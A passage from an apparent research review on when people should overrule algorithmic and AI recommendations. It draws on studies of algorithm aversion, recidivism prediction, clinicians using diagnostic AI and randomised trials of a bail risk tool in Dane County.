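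Most of the conflict comes from differences in experimental design. Logg's volunteers never saw the algorithm err, and neither had Dietvorst's control groups, who preferred the model or were indifferent. The alternative to the algorithm also matters. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results, 88 per cent of participants preferred the model's estimate to another participant's, but only 66 per cent preferred it to their own.

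Both conditions that make people rely less on an algorithm apply to an official who can overrule one, since she compares it with her own judgement and has probably seen it fail. Because of selective labels, a bail judge rarely learns that a recommendation to detain was wrong, so if judges react as Dietvorst's volunteers did, they will lose faith mainly in recommendations to release.

Despite their appreciation of algorithms, people relied on them too little. In another of Logg's experiments, volunteers learned that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. They would have been most accurate if they had adopted its answer outright, but on average they moved their estimates only 34 per cent of the way towards it.

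Dietvorst's volunteers also made a single choice for all the paid forecasts before seeing any of them. That is more like an agency deciding whether to adopt a tool than an official deciding whether to reject one recommendation. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. People may therefore need some power to overrule a tool before they will use it at all, and a tight limit on the size of their changes would limit the damage from bad ones.

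Two later reviews suggest that the task also matters. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the examples of sales forecasting, where people prefer AI, and skin cancer diagnosis, where they are reluctant to use it, even though AI is at least as good as people at both. Bail and child protection decisions seem more like skin cancer diagnosis. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a slight average aversion among consumers (0.21 standard deviations) and argue that this aversion is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Someone who generally prefers human judgement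 may still be good or bad at spotting a particular wrong recommendation.

### Predicting reoffending

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether untrained people could match COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The volunteers predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A simple formula using two facts about each defendant also did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. On this evidence, a judge who overrules COMPAS loses very little accuracy.

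But the volunteers learned the right answer after every prediction, which judges rarely do. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and withheld the feedback from some of them at random. They also added sets of cases in which fewer people reoffended. The table shows the share of correct predictions for two of their four sets.

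| What people had to predict | Share to whom it happened | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

Without feedback, people were far worse than COMPAS at predicting violent crime. They overestimated the risk even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them how rare violent crime was. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time, which is no more accurate than predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence. The gap therefore mostly reflects people overestimating everyone's risk, which an agency could correct by telling officials how often their past predictions came true.

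Ranking people by risk is a better test of whether someone should overrule a tool in a particular case. When the descriptions contained only a few facts, volunteers who received no feedback ranked people about as well as the tools did. Lin and colleagues then added details on matters such as work, friends and drug use. The extra details did not confuse the volunteers, but the formulas ranked people more accurately with them than the volunteers did. In a group of people on probation, the half whom volunteers considered riskiest included 58 per cent of those who later went back to prison or jail, compared with the 50 per cent expected from picking at random. The figure was 74 per cent for the LSI-R, the risk tool used there, and 80 per cent for a model the researchers built from the same facts.

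Participants in those experiments answered without seeing the algorithm's prediction, so the experiments compare people with algorithms but do not test overruling. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) showed lay people machine predictions of reoffending, which changed only a small share of their answers. Green and Chen found that a risk score made lay people's predictions more accurate, but that these people would have done better by copying the score. The clinicians diagnosing brain disorders, described earlier, showed the same pattern.

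Green and Chen's work also suggests that risk scores can change how heavily people weigh risk against other considerations, which can undermine a policy's goals even when predictions improve (as summarised by Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). A judge who sees a risk score might, for instance, predict more accurately but give less thought to a defendant's job or children, and an experiment that scores only predictions would record only the improvement.

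Sele and Chugunova studied people whose role was to monitor an algorithm's recommendations and intervene. Lee and colleagues report that these monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, which is worse than intervening at random. This may be because the facts that mislead the algorithm also mislead the monitor, so the bad recommendation looks right to her. Green (2022) concludes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that most research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably.

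### When person and machine together beat both

The largest collection of evidence on this question from before the spread of generative AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

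On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of people or AI did better alone. Advice usually helped, but the combination did not usually outperform both, and the results were sharply divided.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of person and AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |
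| AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Task was to choose among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Task was to create something, such as text | +0.19 (could be chance) |

Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. People judging hotel reviews would have got four more answers right in every 100 by always following the AI. Those classifying birds got 17 more right in every 100 than the AI did, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

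This is awkward for public agencies, which often adopt a tool because they believe it predicts better than their staff, and the combination lost most when the tool was the better predictor. However, an agency has to compare the tool with staff who know everything they would know in a real case. A child protection worker might predict less accurately than a formula when she has only the recorded facts, but more accurately once she has spoken to the family. The experiments' results also varied enormously, so the averages are a poor guide to any one court or hospital.

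The same researchers have since automated their review in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which uses AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the figures. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out eight unusual ones shrinks it to 0.20. Better AI has therefore not removed the shortfall. The new review covers only generative AI, not simple predictive models, so it adds no evidence on risk scores.

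Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which fits the theoretical case for dividing the work. The earlier review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to settle whether this division helps.

### Explanations and confidence displays

In the 2024 review, performance did not differ significantly when the machine gave reasons or showed how confident it was, though many designers hope these features will help people catch more of its mistakes. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but they report no such association when the comparison is with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others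 in other ways.

Even when people decide better with an AI and its explanations than they do alone, the explanations may not have helped them overrule more wisely. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, people reject 16 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 74 correct decisions. Now suppose explanations make every recommendation more persuasive, so that people reject only eight right ones and four wrong ones. They make 76 correct decisions, but they accept 16 wrong recommendations instead of 10, and the share of their overrulings that are right falls from 38 to 33 per cent. To distinguish better judgement from greater willingness to accept any advice, researchers have to report separately how people treated right and wrong recommendations.

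Showing people an algorithm's confidence also does not reliably stop them from overruling it when they should not. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people could see GPT-4o's exact rating and still rejected too many of its confident answers.

### From volunteers to officials

The few comparisons here suggest that professionals use algorithmic advice no better than lay people do. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions, on subjects such as Brexit and cyber attacks, to 70 American national security professionals and 301 people recruited online. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the lay group's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with a sample from West Point, the US Army's academy, on identifying aircraft. The public rejected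 correct advice from the algorithm 45.1 per cent of the time, and the West Point sample 44.4 per cent. Experiments with doctors are a closer test of expertise on the job.

Laboratory tasks also leave out information that people would have in real cases. Lin and colleagues gave people only facts that were consistent and relevant to risk, and they note that a court also hears lawyers and victims and sees how the defendant behaves. Some of this extra information is what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call noise, striking details that predict little. Removing it probably makes people perform better than they would in court.

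The lack of private information has the opposite effect. In most of these experiments the volunteer sees the same facts as the algorithm, or fewer, so she never has an extra fact that would justify overruling it. She can beat the algorithm only by weighing the facts better, which people have usually failed to do in studies since the 1920s. The fact-checking experiment was an exception, because only the people could search the web. The reoffending experiments are good evidence against overruling a score because one reads the criminal record differently, but very weak evidence against overruling it because of a threat that is not in the record.

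Finally, volunteers who get a case wrong lose only a few cents, and no one goes to jail or gets hurt. They don't have to fear a newspaper story about a defendant they released, and they have no colleagues or professional habits to fall back on. A score that sways volunteers may therefore not sway officials. Lee and colleagues tested this with 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. They showed admissions officers a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models often disagreed about an applicant, but showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise the chance of admission. However, the officers also had the whole application to read, and the score came without a recommended decision.

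## Trials in which doctors receive advice from AI

Unlike online volunteers, the doctors in these experiments have years of practice. Most trials give them written cases or stored images, so they never meet the patient, but a few have taken place in working clinics and screening programmes.

### Planted errors and neglected predictions

Before language models, researchers studied over-reliance by deliberately giving doctors some wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms looked, using the standard scale. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

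| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Great | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped doctors a great deal when the advice was bad but hardly mattered when it was good. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the images with bad advice wrong. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong about 30 per cent of images, so the experiment shows how doctors respond to errors but not how much harm a real product would do.

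Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate. Predictions from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a model with a deliberate bias, such as leaning towards pneumonia in very old patients, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had driven the biased model's prediction, which could have exposed the bias, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, report a study in which AI-written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

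The models in these experiments were invented or are now obsolete. The doctors' reactions may have changed less.

Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring, who also worked on the fact-checking experiment described earlier, ran a study with Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz in which radiologists made the opposite mistake. The radiologists received predictions from an AI model that reads chest X-rays, but gave them too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which summarises a talk by Rajpurkar, reports that the model distinguished sick from healthy patients better than 78 per cent of the 227 radiologists. Because the radiologists underweighted its predictions, their average accuracy still did not improve. They also showed the correlation neglect described earlier. Their readings did improve when they were given the patient's history, which the model did not have.

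The predictions helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the prediction had high confidence, and low-confidence predictions made readings worse. Rajpurkar therefore proposes a form of selective automation in which radiologists see the AI's advice on their share of the cases only when they are unsure.

### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured over-reliance and under-reliance separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built an assistant, CORA, that searches medical texts and then answers questions with citations. It used the language model Llama-4 Scout, whose weights anyone can download, so a clinic could run it without sending patient data elsewhere.

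Forty-six doctors who work in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources given by CORA, an AI system. They marked whether each source supported the answer and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Thirty-seven doctors improved and one got worse. The trial had no comparison group that thought again without CORA or consulted a textbook, so some of the gain may not be due to CORA.

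Chanda and colleagues used two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the doctor switched to the AI's answer. The doctors did so in 110 of 171 cases, or 64.3 per cent.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the doctor kept the right answer. The doctors did so in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6 per cent.

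A perfect doctor would score 100 per cent on both measures. A doctor who ignores the quality of the advice gets two figures that add up to about 100, whether they follow all of it (100 and 0), none of it (0 and 100) or a fixed share. The doctors studied had figures that add up to 129, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

That ability depended heavily on what they thought of the citations.

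| Doctor's view of the sources | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most doctors saw a supporting source and 66 per cent of the others, so citations were a useful sign of accuracy overall. But when a wrong answer looked well sourced, doctors who had the right answer usually switched to it. A source could be about the right disease or drug without answering the question.

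The table does not prove that citations changed doctors' minds. Every answer came with sources, and the doctors decided which sources were supportive after seeing the answer. A doctor who was already starting to accept an answer may have judged its sources more generously. The groups that received wrong advice were also tiny, and the true figure behind the 35 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53 per cent. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with good, merely relevant and contradictory sources.

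### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

A doctor who sees an AI's answer first may anchor on it, starting from that answer and adjusting too little. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists and an AI system that was more accurate than they were. The radiologists were more likely to anchor when they saw the AI's findings immediately than when they recorded their own first. Its advice helped them only slightly, because they also accepted its mistakes.

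*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared giving doctors a language model's opinion before and after they formed their own. In the winter of 2024–25, 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that had been given special instructions. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other group first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference works, then gave their answers to the AI and received its opinion. The software also compared the doctor's opinion with its own and criticised each diagnosis.

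| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors, with the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors, with the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored clearly higher with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw it first or second. The three-point gap between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI scored slightly higher than the doctors it was helping, but that difference could also be chance because it is based on 30 AI answers.

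Having the doctor answer first was meant to keep the two opinions independent, but the AI was influenced by the first opinion too. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases. When GPT-4 had received the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. When it answered first, the figure was 3 per cent. A second opinion that repeats the first may make the doctor more confident in a mistake. A hospital could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

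In an earlier trial with the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores, although GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to their tailored design. Their doctors were also more used to generative AI. Only 8 per cent had never used it, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial.

### Pathologists and a model that is rarely wrong

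Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested PulmoFoundation, a model that classifies images of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each read 658 cases twice, once with the model's prediction and once without, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2 per cent without the model and 91.7 per cent with it. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4. The model alone was right 97.7 per cent of the time, while the best pathologist reached 96.5 per cent with its help.

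The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those 120 (77.5 per cent) and the right one in 26. The 77.5 per cent figure probably overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 readings the same pathologist had also got the case wrong without the model. In the other 12, a pathologist who had been right alone adopted the model's error.

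Chanda's two measures, calculated from the trial's counts, are similar to the results she reported. When pathologists had been wrong without the model and the model was right, they gave the right diagnosis with its help in 473 of 797 readings (59 per cent). When they had been right without the model and the model was wrong, they kept the right diagnosis in 22 of 34 readings (65 per cent). These figures are less precise than they look, because people read the same slide differently on different days. In 20 readings, for example, a pathologist who had been right without the model gave a wrong diagnosis even though the displayed prediction was right.

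The pathologists and the model also tended to get the same cases wrong. Without the model's advice, pathologists were wrong in 72 per cent of the readings where the model was wrong and 15 per cent of those where it was right. Doctors checking the model are therefore least reliable when it is wrong.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

In written cases, someone has already gathered the facts. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a language model during real consultations at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The staff were clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them AI Consult, an assistant that used GPT-4o to check their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The other 51 worked without it.

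NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which AI advice helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy had a cold. She had passed over his high heart rate, but a yellow signal from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

The trial's main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinical officers had AI Consult and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult, but the plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so it remains unclear whether patients benefited. The trial analysed about 9,300 people,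 and Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000.

An expert panel found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers who had AI Consult. The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and rated about 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed 19.5 per cent of the alerts, partly followed 57.3 per cent and rejected 23.2 per cent. The panel judged 716 of the officers' 1,000 responses unjustified. Since officers fully followed only 195 alerts, they disregarded some or all of the advice in at least 521 of the unjustified responses.

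This is the best evidence from real consultations that clinicians under-rely on a language model. However, the panel saw only the records, and an officer may have had an unrecorded reason for her decision, such as a treatment the patient could not afford. Under-reliance may also have hidden some of the tool's benefit. An earlier study in the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. It attributed those results partly to an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool. In the later trial, officers had no extra incentive to use it.

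### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so AI can take over some of the work while a person still reads every image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women. Half had the usual double reading. For the rest, Transpara, a commercial image-reading system, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

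AI-supported reading of mammograms cut the reading workload by 44 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers than double reading, without more false alarms, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. A harder test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 12 per cent fewer with AI, but a fall of that size in such a rare outcome could be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than double reading, and it did.

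In the MASAI trial, radiologists made the final decision about which women to recall for more tests. For the 1 per cent of images with the highest risk, the trial's registered plan made recall the default unless the AI's finding was obviously false. The trial compared two whole systems for reading images, so its main results can't show how often a radiologist was right to reject the AI.

The German study PRAIM shows disagreements between radiologists and AI more clearly. In this study by Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025), 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 463,094 women with or without AI software from the company Vara. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial, although the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about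 the same share of women in both groups.

The software labelled some images normal. It also raised an alert when a radiologist marked an image as unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious.

| Disagreement | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw nothing suspicious, AI raised an alert | 3,959 | 541 | 204 |
| AI labelled the image normal, radiologists referred it for joint review | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |

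When radiologists changed their minds after an alert and recalled the woman, 38 per cent of the recalls found cancer. When they recalled women despite a "normal" label, about 1 per cent did, with 20 cancers found and 1,885 needless recalls. But a missed cancer is far worse than a needless recall. By the rule given earlier for errors that do unequal harm, overruling the "normal" label did more good than harm if finding a cancer at screening is worth more than about 94 needless recalls. Many women might accept that number of needless recalls for each cancer found.

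Radiologists rejected nearly three-quarters of the alerts. Because of selective labels, these figures can't show how many rejections were mistakes. The problem is less severe than in bail decisions, since a missed cancer is usually discovered later.

### Whether a doctor's veto adds safety

In the medical journal article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the investor Vinod Khosla argued that it probably will, at least for cognitive work such as diagnosis. They expect that doctors who correct the AI will soon tend to make care worse. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, disagreed, saying in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". Both sides have a stake in the question, since Khosla runs an investment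 firm and the association represents doctors.

A larger study had results in the same direction as the trials already described. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 Chinese physicians write treatment plans with and without a system called MedGPT Clinical Explorer. Some of the researchers work for the system's maker.

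| Trial | AI system | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4, specially instructed | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with a search system | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | PulmoFoundation | 83% | 92% | 98% |
| Wang and colleagues | MedGPT Clinical Explorer | 53 points | 66 points | about 85 points |

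The figure of 87.5 per cent follows from Chanda's counts. Wang's scores measure how many of an expert panel's requirements a plan covers, which favours thorough writing. A busy doctor may not write down steps she would take anyway.

If the AI alone is as accurate as the doctor with AI, the doctor's decisions to overrule it must have introduced as many errors as they corrected. Overruling then improves safety only if the errors it corrects are more harmful than those it introduces. In the two trials that report enough detail, overruling introduced more errors than it corrected.

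| | Chanda and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 736 | 5,264 |
| Correct if doctors had always followed the AI | 644 | 5,144 |
| AI's errors that doctors corrected | 31 | 26 |
| AI's right answers that doctors rejected | 67 | 344 |
| Correct in fact | 608 | 4,826 |

The doctors' two reliance figures were around 60 to 65 per cent in both trials, so why did the veto cost so much more in the second? The answer lies in how often the doctor was the one who was right. Take the cases in which either the doctor or the AI was right at first, but not both, and let *s* be the share in which it was the doctor. If *A* is the rate of adopting right advice and *R* the rate of resisting wrong advice, the veto raises accuracy only when

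*sR* > (1 − *s*)(1 − *A*).

With the dermatology doctors' rates, *s* would have to be above 36 per cent, but it was 22 per cent. With the pathologists' rates, it would have to be above about 39 per cent, but it was 4 per cent. As models improve, *s* falls, so doctors must get better at judging advice just to avoid doing more damage. The language models in these trials are already old. With GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout, CORA scored 93 per cent on the larger set of questions that the doctors' questions came from.

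The dermatology doctors' overrulings would still do more good than harm if the average error they corrected was more than 2.2 times as harmful as the average error they introduced. For the pathologists, the ratio would have to be more than 13. Such ratios are possible, since doctors may be best at spotting absurd and dangerous advice, but neither trial graded its errors by harm. The German screening figures show that a veto with a very low success rate can be worth having when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

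These trials also leave out much of what doctors know in practice. The AI and the doctor saw the same question or slide, so the doctor had no extra information of the kind Njeri got from her stethoscope. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, found that help from Google's Gemini raised nine primary care doctors' adherence to guidelines from 50.5 to 70.0 per cent. But doctors may be better than AI at judging what is practical. The paper also cites a study in real clinics in which doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI.

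Another argument for the veto is that a model may fail in a new setting. PulmoFoundation was noticeably worse at telling primary from metastatic tumours on surgical slides from two other hospitals. A doctor might catch such failures, but Dratsch's and Jabbour's experiments suggest that she would miss many. She may also become less vigilant over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30 per cent of the AI's warnings of a blood clot in the lung, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the warnings were usually right, or stopped checking them. A hospital can find out which by having other radiologists review a random sample of the scans without seeing the AI's answer.

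## Randomised trials in courts and public agencies

Most of the trials with doctors used cases whose answers the researchers already knew. Bail hearings have no known correct answer, and the law generally requires an official to decide them, so researchers can randomise the advice but not who decides. The official sees the algorithm's output in a randomly chosen set of cases and works without it in the rest, but makes the final decision in all of them. Because the two sets of cases are alike on average, any consistent difference between them comes from the advice.

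Comparing a court before and after it adopts a tool is much less reliable than running a randomised trial. Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced a tool in 2017. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, report that around the same time the county shortened the wait for a first hearing, sent more text reminders of court dates and replaced some arrests with citations. Any of these changes could have affected how many people missed court, but in a randomised trial they affect both groups equally.

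Randomisation also avoids part of the selective labels problem, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases with advice and 1,000 without, and 750 defendants in each group would attend court and not offend if released without bail. Nobody can observe that total, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. If she releases 560 of these defendants without advice and 540 with it, she has demanded bail needlessly from 20 more people with advice. The difference would still be 20 if the total were 700. The opposite error, releasing someone who then offends or misses court, can be observed in both groups. The trial can therefore measure how advice changed each kind of error, although the total number of needless demands for bail stays unknown.

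### The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

Dane County's tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is a points system that dozens of American jurisdictions had adopted by 2020. It uses nine factors drawn from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines these with the county's own policies and resources to recommend either a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit, or cash bail, which requires one. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home, so it does not always lead to detention.

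From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judicial officer at the first hearing received a printout of the scores and recommendation in a random half of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and formula both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
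| Judge and formula both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Judge was more lenient than the formula | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge was harsher than the formula | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| **All disagreements** | **284 (30.1%)** | **232 (24.5%)** |

Only the 24.5 per cent is an override rate, since a judge cannot overrule a recommendation she has not seen. The first column shows that the judge made the same choice as the formula 70 per cent of the time without any advice, so most of the recommendations she seemed to follow matched what she would have done anyway. The printout increased agreement by only about six cases in every 100.

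The printout made no significant difference to the judge's overall error rate, to needless demands for cash bail or to releases that went wrong, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also found no sign that it helped her choose better cases in which to overrule the algorithm. However, the same judge decided the cases with and without printouts. She may have learned from the printouts and applied the same reasoning when she had none, which would make the advice look less influential than it was.

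### How the recommendations would have done alone

The formula never set anyone's bail in this trial, but the researchers knew what it recommended in every case. When the judge granted a signature bond, the researchers could see how the defendant behaved and whether the recommendation was right. When the judge and the formula both chose cash bail, they were either both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in their accuracy. The uncertainty comes entirely from cases in which the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash. There were 89 of these among the 943 cases without a printout. The judge was right in all 89 if every defendant would have misbehaved on a signature bond, and the formula was right in all 89 if none would have. The difference in accuracy is therefore uncertain by 9.4 percentage points in either direction, a range of about 19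 points.

The cases in which the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation narrow this range. In those cases, she demanded cash bail against the recommendation only 7.4 per cent of the time. She released some defendants of a kind she would otherwise have held, so researchers could see how they behaved. Because the two groups are alike, this information applies to both and reduces the range to 15 points or less. If the whole range lies on one side of zero and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the trial shows whether the judge or the algorithm does better, even without a group of cases decided by the algorithm alone.

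In Dane County, following the recommendations alone would clearly have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, while any difference in mistaken releases could be due to chance. The formula was harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in 36 per cent of the cases without a printout, while the judge demanded it in 25 per cent of them.

How the judge compares with the formula depends on the weight given to each of the two errors. For new violent crime, the judge did better if needless cash bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, she did clearly better only if needless bail counts at least 1.63 times as much. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the formula clearly did better.

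These results depend heavily on where the county set its threshold. Only about 5 per cent of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so a judge who never demanded cash bail would be right roughly 95 per cent of the time on that measure. The actual judge may have done better than the formula because she was more lenient in general, not because she could tell which defendants it had misclassified. The county could have gained part of that advantage by changing the formula to recommend cash bail less often. The trial is good evidence against letting this formula set bail in its existing form, but much weaker evidence that the judge had useful private information. Researchers who studied court records elsewhere, with other tools and thresholds, have reached less favourable conclusions about judges.

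Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for cases in which the judge should simply follow the recommendation, using new crime as the outcome. The only such cases they found had fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime, plus the flag for violence. Following the recommendation in these cases would cut the error rate by an estimated 0.4 of a percentage point under the least favourable assumptions.

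The researchers then gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model, and told it to act as a Dane County judge. It was also harsher than the real judge and would have required unnecessary cash bail much more often. This result is now mainly of historical interest because Llama 3 belongs to an earlier generation of models and received none of the other information available at a hearing.

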